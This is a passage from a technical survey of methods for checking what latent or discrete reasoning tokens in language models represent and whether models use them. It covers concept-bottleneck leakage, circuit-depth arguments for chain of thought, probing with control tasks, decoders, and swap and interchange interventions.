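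### Parts of a layer without a codebook

Codebooks force information through discrete symbols only in the parts of a network where researchers install them. Some of Tamkin and colleagues' models have codebooks only on the attention heads, so information can still bypass them through the MLP blocks.

This bypass works only within a single position, because an MLP block cannot move information between positions. Anything that travels between positions must still go through a head and its codes. That may explain why attention codebooks barely affected performance on the finite state machine. To predict what comes next, the network has to carry forward which of 100 states it was in. This takes at most 6.6 bits, and one code from a codebook of 2,000 can carry 11. The MLP blocks can do the rest with continuous vectors. If only the MLP blocks had codebooks, the heads could carry continuous information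 from one position to the next.

Even if every head and MLP block has a codebook, information can bypass a particular code when another layer holds a copy of that information. Tamkin and colleagues' network, for example, has copies of the current state in other layers.

### Symbols that carry more than their labels

The best-known work on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then use only those predictions to choose a label, such as the species. Most represent each concept by a probability or another continuous score.

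Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that these scores contained information beyond the concepts. They attributed this to joint training, in which a single loss trains both parts of the model, so a concept score can lower the loss by encoding anything that helps predict the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this leakage occurs even without joint training. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was always "no". A model that received only these values could only guess whether a digit was odd or even.

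Researchers trained a network to predict two concepts, one of which was "is a 4", and froze it. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even using only the two predicted probabilities, and it was right 69% of the time. The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much the image resembles a 4, which varies between a 1 and a 7 even though neither is a 4. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that this happens because the scores are roughly a projection of the data onto a few directions, which preserves some of the data's structure.

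Another experiment shows how leakage can make up for a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive when at least two of them were true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be sure of the label when those two agree, which is half the time. Otherwise they have to guess, so their overall accuracy is 75%. A jointly trained model whose bottleneck had scores for only two concepts was more than 90% accurate, because it had encoded information about the third concept in those scores.

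Rounding each score to yes or no removes the finer detail, as choosing a discrete code does. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded concepts can convey a lot when there are enough of them. They labelled digits with random concepts, each defined by an arbitrary dividing line through the space of images, and again trained a network to tell odd from even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with probabilities |
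|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

None of these concepts meant anything to a person, so a set of discrete symbols can support good answers without having any of the meanings a reader would look for.

Readable codes can also leak information about the answer. Suppose codes 41 and 87 both appear only when a problem involves division, so a reader labels both "division". If the model writes 41 when the answer is even and 87 when it is odd, the label is correct on every problem, but the choice of code also carries one bit about the answer. A codebook with many near-synonyms can leak a lot of information this way.

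Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage persisted when models had extra unlabelled slots for missing concepts, and when models were trained to make their concepts uncorrelated. The second remedy can fail because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The researchers suggest minimising the mutual information between concepts directly and involving experts in defining the concepts.

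*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies what those concepts leave out and stays separate from the part of the representation that people can change. To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a second training loss, which measures the error in the predicted label after all the predicted concepts are replaced with the correct ones. The model must then learn to respond to corrected concepts.

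He tested this on identifying bird species from an incomplete list of 22 concepts. One model had 500 extra unlabelled activations in its bottleneck and reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. It predicted the concepts about as well as the other model and improved when given correct concept values. It also relied on much the same concepts. Of the five inputs that mattered most for each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3, compared with 2.0 without the additional loss.

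This is good evidence that a model can leak and still use its concepts. The concepts still don't fully explain the answer, and Espinosa Zarlenga describes them as partial explanations. Much of the 26-point difference in accuracy presumably comes from the 500 activations that have no labels. A list of latent tokens would also be only a partial explanation if the tokens affected the answer but most of the computation happened elsewhere.

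### What has to pass through the symbols

Although the bypasses can carry a great deal of information, they allow only a limited number of steps in sequence. In a standard transformer, a later layer can read a hidden state from layer 5, at the same position or a later one, but an earlier layer cannot. Every path through the hidden states therefore climbs towards the last layer. The only way back to the bottom is for the model to choose a token and read it as input:

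layer 1 → layer 2 → … → last layer → choice of token → layer 1 at the next position

If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass through the layers can perform, some intermediate result must go through the identity of a generated token. In Qwen3-8B, later layers can read any of the 73,728 numbers stored at an abstract token's position, but no more than 6 bits per token can return to the first layer. Filler tokens can't return any information to the first layer, because the model doesn't choose them. They let a network do more calculations in parallel, as in 3SUM, but not more consecutive steps.

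Researchers make this argument precise by treating a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple operations whose depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The depth of a transformer's forward pass hardly grows with the length of the input. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems without intermediate steps. They also prove that with T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T operations can solve.

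He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a trained model can do without the content of its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that if we replace a model's chain with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained.

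Their main test asks for the result of a long sequence of operations, each drawn from the 60 in the group A₅. This is like turning an object repeatedly and reporting which of 60 orientations it ends up in, where the order of the turns matters. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every turn were right every time, on sequences of up to 128 turns. When He and colleagues replaced what the models had written with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

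Models trained without a chain could track the object for only about 8 turns with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Adding layers extends the limit, but a long enough sequence will exceed it.

On such a task, a model has to use its symbols, but people may not be able to read them. An orientation takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, so it would fit in one abstract token from a vocabulary of 64. The model could assign the 60 orientations to tokens in any order, or split the information between a token and earlier ones. He and colleagues note that their theorems do not require the chain to be readable or to describe the reasoning faithfully.

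*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential computation a model can do between points that people can read. It counts the operations in the longest chain of elementary steps, such as additions and multiplications. For Google's Gemma 3 models, a single pass has at most 4,490 operations in sequence in the smallest version and 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter version. The count restarts at each token people can read but keeps growing across tokens they can't. With 128 unreadable tokens, the limit for the larger model would be about 1.5 million, much as it would be with 128 continuous latent vectors.

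One assumption behind the argument is that the task has no shortcut. If the 60 operations are additions on a clock with 60 positions, their order doesn't matter, and a network can find the total in one pass by counting how often each operation occurs. Small transformers trained without a chain solved this version at 128 steps. Those trained with a chain still fell to chance when He and colleagues erased it, because they had never learned the shortcut. So if removing the tokens lowers a model's accuracy, that model relied on them, but the task may not require them.

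The argument also assumes that chosen tokens are the only way back to the first layer. This assumption does not hold for Coconut, which feeds back continuous vectors, or for networks with recurrent layers or a memory of stored activations. In these designs, long sequential calculations can run without passing through any symbol.

There is also a gap in the mathematics. Nobody has proved that circuits of fixed depth, with the kinds of operation that transformers use, are unable to solve the A₅ task. Most complexity theorists believe it, but it remains a conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a proof that needs no conjecture. A transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, d numbers per head and p bits per number cannot apply L functions in sequence to an input of n tokens if

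H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Qwen3-8B has 32 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits, which makes the left side of the condition 65,536. Even for a single-layer network, the condition would hold only for inputs of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, about 10⁷⁷. The result supports the general principle but does not apply to any real model.

In practice, it is hard to know whether an ordinary problem is deep enough. A grade-school word problem may take four or five steps of arithmetic, which could fit within the dozens of layers of a modern model. On such problems, depth doesn't guarantee that the symbols matter. The results that He and colleagues report for larger models don't settle this either. Given the A₅ task in words, Qwen3 models scored at most 3% without a chain, even with only four turns. But they did equally badly on two sets of operations that a single pass could handle in principle, so depth can't explain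 the failure.

The argument also doesn't identify which tokens carry the necessary steps. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B solved only about a third of the problems when He and colleagues replaced its reasoning with filler and made it answer at once. With Abstract Chain-of-Thought, however, the model writes ordinary text after the abstract string. Even if a problem is too deep for a single pass, the necessary steps may go through that text instead of the abstract tokens.

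## Checking what a token stands for

Even when a network's computation has to pass through its tokens, researchers still have to work out what each token means. Their methods range from reading lists of examples to training a second network that translates the tokens into text. Most of these methods only observe the network, so they can show that a token is readable or that it matches an activation, but not that the network uses it.

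### Lists of examples

The simplest method is to run the network on many inputs, collect the ones where a particular code appears, and look for something they share. Someone who finds code 41 in twenty problems, all involving division, will probably call it the division code.

Such lists can suggest a meaning but are a poor test of it. They leave out problems that involve division but don't produce the code. The reader also picks the label after seeing the examples, and in a large codebook some codes will look meaningful by chance. Suppose 10,000 codes appear at random, and a reader checks five examples of each code for 20 properties, each true of a tenth of all problems. The chance that five random problems all have a given property is 1 in 100,000, so the reader should expect about two perfect matches. If four out of five examples are enough, the reader should expect about 90 matches.

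### Precision and recall

A fairer test fixes the label first and then applies it to new problems. Precision is the share of the code's appearances for which the label is correct. Recall is the share of cases fitting the label in which the code appears. For example, code 41 might give these results on 1,000 new problems:

| | Division | No division | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 41 appears | 120 | 30 | 150 |
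| Code 41 does not appear | 80 | 770 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The precision is 120/150, or 80%, and the recall is 120/200, or 60%. Using the code to detect division gives the right result for 890 problems out of 1,000, but even always guessing "no division" would be right for 800.

Precision also depends on how common the property is. In the table, the code appears in 60% of division problems and 3.75% of the others. If those rates stayed the same but only 5% of problems involved division, precision would fall to 46%. This makes the 97.1% precision of the state codes in Codebook Features more impressive, because each of the 100 states is rare.

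Low recall can mean that a code is unreliable, but it can also mean that the network has several codes for the same thing. If code 87 appears in 70 of the 80 division problems that code 41 misses, the two codes together have a recall of 95%.

High precision can be misleading because many properties occur together. Division problems often contain words such as "each" or "equally", so a code that marks these words could score almost as well as one that marks the operation. Telling the two apart requires division problems that lack these words and other problems that contain them, and a random sample of new problems may include few of either.

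### Comparing a token with the hidden states

Precision and recall measure how well a code matches properties of the problem. Researchers use probes to test whether the code also matches something the network has computed. In the model that adds three digits, they would record the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, train a probe to predict x + y from it on some of the inputs, and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

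The same comparison can show how much information the token loses. If a fixed rule chooses the symbol s from the hidden state h, the symbol cannot reveal more about a value v than the state does:

I(v; s) ≤ I(v; h)

Suppose a probe recovers the partial sum from h 98% of the time, but the best guess from the symbol alone is right only 70% of the time. Then h contains information about the partial sum that the symbol leaves out, and a bypass could carry that information to the answer.

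A token can still add information at another position. The hidden state where the answer appears may not contain the partial sum until attention brings it in from the token's position, and probes at successive layers could show whether this happens. If the model samples its tokens at random, the token also records the result of the draw, which no earlier state could contain.

When a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't use. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) includes a test of whether a candidate item belongs with a given latent reasoning state. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the state, did no better than chance. The paper's nonlinear method was right 76.2% of the time for one model and 74.2% for another.

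A successful probe can mislead too, because it may do part of the calculation itself. Suppose a hidden state contains the digits x and y as two separate numbers, and the network never adds them. A linear probe can still recover x + y perfectly by giving each number a weight of 1.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and trained probes to predict those labels instead. Each word kept its label in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which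 label.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can also memorise most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to recover, which helps a probe to memorise.

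*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises these control tasks for not resembling language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, because hidden states that identify the word would supply much of the information the probe needs.

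*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise its labels needs more bits, so it scores worse even if its final accuracy is high.

For latent tokens, the most useful control depends on what else could explain the probe's success. One possibility is position, since the first token in a string will often go with the first step of a solution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in probes that predict whether copying a given hidden state from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among states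 at the same position. The real probes had picked up more than position, since they beat this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Random labels would not reveal that the linear probe adds x and y itself. The probe could not memorise a random number for each of the 100 pairs of digits, so it would look highly selective. A better control would be a quantity that the network's task does not require, such as x + 2y. If the probe recovers this as easily as x + y, its success on x + y shows only that the hidden state contains the two digits.

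Even a highly selective probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. The small network that computes i + j and then multiplies the sum by zero could pass all these tests.

### Translating tokens into text

A decoder takes a string of latent tokens and produces ordinary text, which researchers compare with a reference solution. The text is easier to follow than a list of probe accuracies, but the decoder may add content that the tokens don't contain. A decoder trained on a million written solutions has learned what solutions usually look like, so it can fill gaps with whatever is most plausible.

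One example in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* concerns James, who runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The question is how many metres he runs in total. DLR's answer, 540, is correct. The decoded steps and the reference solution are:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Text decoded from the codes | 3 × 60 = 180 | 180 × 3 = 540 |
| Reference solution | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 × 60 = 540 |

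Both methods correctly solve the problem. The decoder didn't see the question, but its text has the right numbers and mentions sprints, so the codes probably carried much information about this problem. The text still doesn't show whether the model computed 180 or 9.

The model may have multiplied 3 by 60 first, as in the text. Or its codes may represent the reference solution, which is the kind it learned to encode, and the decoder may have rearranged the steps into another familiar pattern. Or the model may have computed 540 from the question without using the codes. The text and the answer could be the same in all three cases. Probes for 180 and 9 would give some evidence about which value the model represents, but only an intervention could show whether the answer depends on the codes.

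The decoder adds some details. In the sprint problem it turns metres into miles, and in another problem Eliza becomes Ethan. When a question asks how many slices of pizza each of two people gets, the decoded text does the right arithmetic but concludes that there were "45 people at the party". Chang and colleagues regard such errors as trivial because the arithmetic survives. But a decoder that invents details can also invent a plausible step of arithmetic, which would be much harder for a reader to notice.

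In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and it produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The model has to work out how many years it will take to make a profit. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.5 to get 135, then multiplies that by 12, which makes no sense as a solution. The model still gives the correct answer, one year. Either the decoder mistranslated the codes or the model didn't need what they contained. Chang and colleagues conclude from their examples that the tokens are "a reliable causal carrier of the computation graph", but decoded text can't establish that, and this example is evidence against it.

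*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines a related technique, in which one language model describes the activations of another. In a controlled test, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model instead of in the activations. When the other model lacked that information, the describing model still used it to make up answers. A description can also repeat information from the input. This is a particular concern for Token Assorted, whose decoder receives a summary of the question and could take the numbers in its text from that summary.

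### Comparing decoded values with other problems

Word problems reuse small and round numbers, so a decoder's text will sometimes match the right values by chance. One way to estimate how often is to score the text against the wrong problems. Suppose the decoded text contains the intermediate values of the reference solution for 60% of problems, but also contains those of a randomly chosen other problem 20% of the time. The evidence for problem-specific content is then the 40-percentage-point gap. The other problem should have the same number of steps and numbers of a similar size, because otherwise the baseline may be too easy to beat.

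Researchers can also disrupt the tokens before decoding them. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, replacing the hidden states with zeros or shuffling them between problems reduced predictions to chance, apart from what could be inferred from the answer options. A decoder that still produced the right solution after such a change would have to be getting it from a source other than the hidden states.

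A decoder also does not always produce sensible reasoning. Wei and colleagues recovered no chain of thought from Render-of-Thought, the continuous system they tested, even though its answers depended on having latent vectors in place. This makes their recovery of reasoning from DLR's codes more meaningful. But these controls show only that the decoded text belongs to the right problem. In the sprint example, both 180 and 9 do, so the order of the steps would remain uncertain.

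### What researchers have recovered from continuous latents

The most systematic studies of latent reasoning concern continuous vectors, not discrete tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied two such methods, Coconut and CODI, using small language models (GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B) and six latent reasoning steps per problem. CODI trains a model to reason both in words and in vectors, and aligns the hidden states of the two.

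They first tested whether the models needed the vectors by ending the latent reasoning early. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors as with all six, while models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps. They also trained models that could answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning with latent vectors. On the logic problems, latent reasoning then improved on direct answers by at most 0.4 percentage points, so its earlier advantage had apparently come from the training data. They therefore looked for reasoning only in grade-school arithmetic, where the vectors made a difference.

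The logit lens turned each vector into a list of its ten highest-scoring words or numbers. One problem asks how long Carmen spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut model based on GPT-2, 3 and 10 were on the list for one vector, and 30 was at the top of the list for the next. Later lists contained 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70. A program searched for such sequences by working backwards from the answer and looking for the inputs to each step at earlier positions. It ignored the operations because the vectors rarely showed whether a step was an addition or a multiplication.

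For the problems this model answered correctly, the search found the complete reference solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and allowing the program to take inputs from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% when the program could take inputs from the question but only 8% to 17% when it couldn't, because their vectors generally contained the results of steps and not the inputs.

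As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists of ten were not so long that almost any solution would appear in them. However, solutions to other problems are easy to rule out because they usually have different numbers and answers. A harder control would be a solution that uses the question's own numbers and reaches the right answer by the wrong steps.

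The search also found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong, so the right steps can evidently be present even when the answer doesn't follow them.

A second method does not require a known solution. It takes the highest-ranked number at each vector, finds calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. If the 30 in Carmen's problem comes from 10 × 3, changing three crosswords to four should turn it into 40. For the Coconut model based on GPT-2, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. Complete solutions were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers, and up to 49 points less common when Coconut used the larger language model.

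This test is stronger than a match with a reference solution because a decoder's general knowledge of arithmetic can't explain why the right vector changes by the right amount. It needs questions in which every number is different, so that it is clear which one to change. This rules out the sprint problem, which has two 3s. Because the test changes the question and not the vector, it shows what the vector represents but not whether the answer depends on it.

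Other researchers tested that dependence in a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,000 short problems with two intermediate results. In one, a team of three recruits five people, and then each member recruits two more, so the intermediate results are 8 and 16 and the answer is 24. The first intermediate result appeared in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth, often with high probability even when the final answer was wrong.

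Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while using problems with different results lowered it. When the second result was changed in this way, the model gave the answer that fit the new value much more often than after a random replacement, though it often kept its original answer. Removing the specific numbers from the model's representation of the question reduced accuracy from about 55% to almost zero, and restoring the latent vectors brought it back to about 20%. So the model used the values in its vectors, but they were not enough to solve most of the problems without the numbers in the question.

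Both studies used small models trained on written solutions, so the models may have learned to represent human-like steps. The results may not carry over to discrete tokens, since a discrete token conveys only which token it is. The logit lens may work less well when the model's output step has learned to predict the next latent token instead of an ordinary word.

### Token frequencies

For Abstract Chain-of-Thought, whose tokens have no decoder, Ramji and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence. After reinforcement learning, the model used one of its 64 tokens, F, far more than the rest, and the frequencies roughly followed a power law. If r is a token's rank by frequency, its share is

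f(r) ≈ C / r^a

where C is a constant. For words in human languages, a is close to 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With 64 tokens and a = 1, the most common token would make up about 21% of the text, the second about 11%, and the last about 0.3%. Ramji and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the model has learned meaningful concepts, some of which it reuses often and some of which it saves for rare occasions.

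Random processes can produce the same pattern with meaningless words. If someone types at random, hitting each of the 26 letters and the space bar with equal probability, and every string between spaces counts as a word, then each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each one 27 times rarer. Frequency therefore falls by a factor of 27 each time rank rises by a factor of about 26. This gives a = log 27 / log 26, or about 1.01, which is almost exactly Zipf's law.

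Copying has a similar effect. If a writer usually repeats a random word from the text so far and occasionally adds a new one, common words become more common and word frequencies approach a power law. Reinforcement learning may involve comparable feedback, because a token the model writes often also takes part in more updates. That could make one token dominant without giving it a stable meaning.

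Two experiments by Ramji and colleagues show that language-like token frequencies are weak evidence that the tokens mean anything. In one, they tried drawing the tokens for the random strings used at the start of training from a power-law distribution, which gave the strings the frequencies of a language but no content. In the other, they applied reinforcement learning without the warm-up. The model still came to use several tokens often, at about equal rates, and others very rarely, although it scored slightly lower on MATH-500 than the model they started from. They point out that these frequencies fit a power law less well than the successful model's, which is some evidence that the warm-up changed how the model uses its tokens, but not evidence of what any token means.

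Suppose we collected all the tokens the model wrote for 500 problems and randomly redistributed them among the problems. Each token would be as frequent as before, but the strings would no longer be related to the problems. To tell the real strings from the shuffled ones, we would need to know which problems token F appears in and whether those problems have anything in common.

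## Testing by intervention whether the model uses its tokens

Shuffling strings between problems can also test whether the model itself uses them. An experimenter can give the model a question together with the string it wrote for a different question. Most of its answers should be wrong if it works them out from the string, but they should not change if it answers from the question alone.

### Signalling and listening

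Researchers who train artificial agents to communicate have met the same problem. In their experiments, the agents are neural networks that play a game together and can send each other symbols, which get their meaning only through training. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues distinguish signalling from listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or how it acts. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change what it does.

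Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in simple games. An agent's messages were related to its own moves even when they had little effect on the other agent. This could happen because the sender used the same internal features to choose its moves and its messages, which made the two correlate without any communication. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommended measuring listening directly, by changing the message and recording the effect on the receiver.

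A model with latent tokens is both their sender and their receiver. Precision, probes and decoded text measure signalling, which is whether the tokens depend on the problem. Version B of the model that adds three digits has perfect signalling because it always writes the correct partial sum, but no part of the model uses that sum.

### Replacing the tokens

Most tests of listening measure how much accuracy a model loses when an experimenter replaces its tokens and leaves the question alone. Wei and colleagues write this as

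Λ = A_base − A_ι

where A_base is the accuracy with the model's own tokens and A_ι is the accuracy after intervention ι. The common interventions are:

| Test | What the model receives instead of its own string |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Random vectors | Random numbers, usually scaled to the length of ordinary token vectors |
| Constant sequence | The same valid string for every problem |
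| Swap | The string from another problem |
| Reordering | Its own tokens in a random order |
| Truncation | Only the first few of its own tokens |
| Targeted edit | A symbol chosen to produce a specific new answer |

Interface interventions disrupt the channel by deleting the tokens or replacing them with random vectors. Using a constant sequence or swapping tokens is a content intervention, which keeps the channel working but supplies the wrong information.

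Two more versions of the adding model show why one test is not enough. Version C adds x, y and z directly from the input, like version B, but it has always run with a familiar symbol in place and produces nonsense without one. Version D adds the symbol to z, like version A, but if the symbol is missing or unrecognisable, it falls back on adding the three digits itself. If version A also produces nonsense without a familiar symbol, the tests give these accuracies:

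| | Deletion | Random vector | Symbol always 9 | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A: uses the symbol | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Version B: ignores the symbol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Version C: needs a symbol but ignores its meaning | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Version D: uses the symbol but has a fallback | 100% | 100% | 10% | 6.7% |

The small percentages are cases where the replacement happens to equal the correct partial sum.

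An experimenter who used only deletion would wrongly conclude that C uses its symbol's meaning and that D doesn't. The swap gives the correct result for all four versions, and the interface tests also show what happens when the channel fails.

Wei and colleagues' definition of reasoning in latent states requires that deleting the latents changes the model's answers and that a decoder can recover a valid solution from them. Version C would meet both requirements, because it writes the correct partial sum and breaks down when that sum is deleted, but its answers do not depend on the sum's value. A system can therefore satisfy the definition without using the reasoning it contains. Wei and colleagues also run content interventions, which can detect such a case.

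### Unnatural inputs

A replacement can also lower accuracy because the model has never seen anything like it. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models write a few continuous vectors that should represent a helpful intermediate picture, such as a close-up of one part of the image. For one of them, Monet, accuracy after supervised training changed as follows:

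| Latents supplied to Monet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own | 76% |
| From part of an unrelated image | 75% |
| Random noise | 71% |
| All zeros | 41% |
| None | 78% |

Replacing Monet's latents with zeros hurt its performance, but removing them entirely improved it slightly. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the model in some way other than by depriving it of latents it needed. A test that used only zeros would have wrongly suggested that Monet relied heavily on its latents.

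Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a model called Mirage, reported in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. Setting its latents to values near zero made one version repeat itself, and accuracy collapsed. Replacing them with noise had a negligible effect. The noise had the same mean and spread as the real latents, so it was more like the vectors the model normally processes. Matching only the length of a vector, as Wei and colleagues did, is a weaker precaution, because two vectors of equal length can point in very different directions.

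Viveiros and colleagues point out that the tests are asymmetric. If even one uninformative replacement leaves accuracy unchanged, the model didn't need its own latents to reach that accuracy. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because the replacement could have removed information or disrupted the model.

Swapping in real tokens avoids the most obvious disruption, but it still creates unfamiliar combinations. In training, a question about three crosswords always came with tokens for that question. A model might respond to the mismatch in a way that reveals little about how it normally works.

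### When a replacement has no effect

An unchanged answer can also have several causes. One is that the two swapped strings are almost the same, so the swap hardly changes the model's input. Li and colleagues compared latents from 100 examples covering several kinds of task and found that latents at the same position were very similar, increasingly so towards the end of the sequence. Such a model may be able to use its latents even though they contain almost nothing specific to the problem. Replacing them with noise or a clearly different constant sequence is then a better test than a swap.

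Redundancy can also hide a model's dependence on its tokens. If two tokens record the same partial sum and the model can use either, changing one may have no effect, as with the duplicated state codes in Tamkin and colleagues' network. In a written string, experimenters can avoid this problem by replacing every token at once.

Experimenters also need to know which route to the answer each test blocks. Swapping the tokens tests mainly their identities, because a transformer then recomputes the hidden states at their positions, which can still attend to the correct question. Deleting the tokens also removes those hidden states. To test what the states contain, experimenters have to copy the stored keys and values between problems, as Brauer and colleagues did with rows of dots.

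### Predicting the new answer

Accuracy tests show whether answers get worse, but not whether they change as the tokens' meanings predict. An interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tests this directly. It starts with a hypothesis about the calculation, such as "the symbol holds x + y, and the model then adds z".

The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records its symbol. They then run it on another input, the base, but put in the source's symbol. Suppose the base is 3, 4, 5 and the source is 6, 3, 1:

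| Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 14 | The model added the source's partial sum, 9, to the base's third digit, 5 |
| 12 | The model ignored the new symbol |
| 10 | The model copied the source's final answer |

Repeating this for many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. Version A scores 100%. Version B scores 6.7%, or 0% if the experimenter leaves out pairs with equal partial sums.

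If the prediction holds for every pair, the hypothesised calculation is a causal abstraction of the network, which is a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the parts it describes. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT reproduced parts of a logical calculation the researchers had written down in advance, but a simpler network did not.

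A symbol can score high even if it represents more than the hypothesised quantity. For example, a model could have 100 symbols, one for each pair of values of x and y, but use only the sum of x and y afterwards. It would do as well on the test as version A. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may use the symbol for something the experimenter did not consider.

Wei and colleagues used a version of this test on CALR, the continuous system they propose in place of DLR. They paired problems that had the same final answer but different first intermediate results. For example, one problem might involve three boxes of four pens plus five more (12, then 17), and the other two boxes of five plus seven more (10, then 17). If the model uses the second problem's intermediate result in the first problem, it should answer 10 + 5 = 15 instead of 17.

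CALR writes its latents in four blocks. Wei and colleagues replaced the second block with the one from the paired problem and had the model regenerate the last two. A separate network, which did not see the question, then answered from the original first two blocks and the two regenerated ones. It gave the predicted answer for 75% of the problems in one set of 120 and 80% in another set of 120.

They also ran two controls. When they changed the second block only after the model had written all four, the predicted answer appeared 0.8% of the time, so in the main test the new value must have reached the answer through the later blocks. When the paired problem had the same intermediate result but a different final answer, the model kept its original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, the same rates as when they replaced the block with itself. These controls make it unlikely that the effect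 came from general disruption or from copying the other problem's answer. Wei and colleagues did not run this test on DLR's codes.

### The tests on DLR and Render-of-Thought

For DLR, Wei and colleagues relied on changes in accuracy. They drew 300 problems at random from the 1,319 in the GSM8K-Aug test set and used them to test both DLR and Render-of-Thought, which also learns its latents from images of written rationales. They tested the version of DLR that had finished supervised training but not reinforcement learning.

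Each system first wrote its own latents from the question. Wei and colleagues then changed what the part that gives the answer received:

| | DLR | Render-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| Own latents | 53% | 43% |
| Another problem's latents | 53% | 42% |
| One constant sequence | 53% | 43% |
| Random vectors | 52% | 1% |
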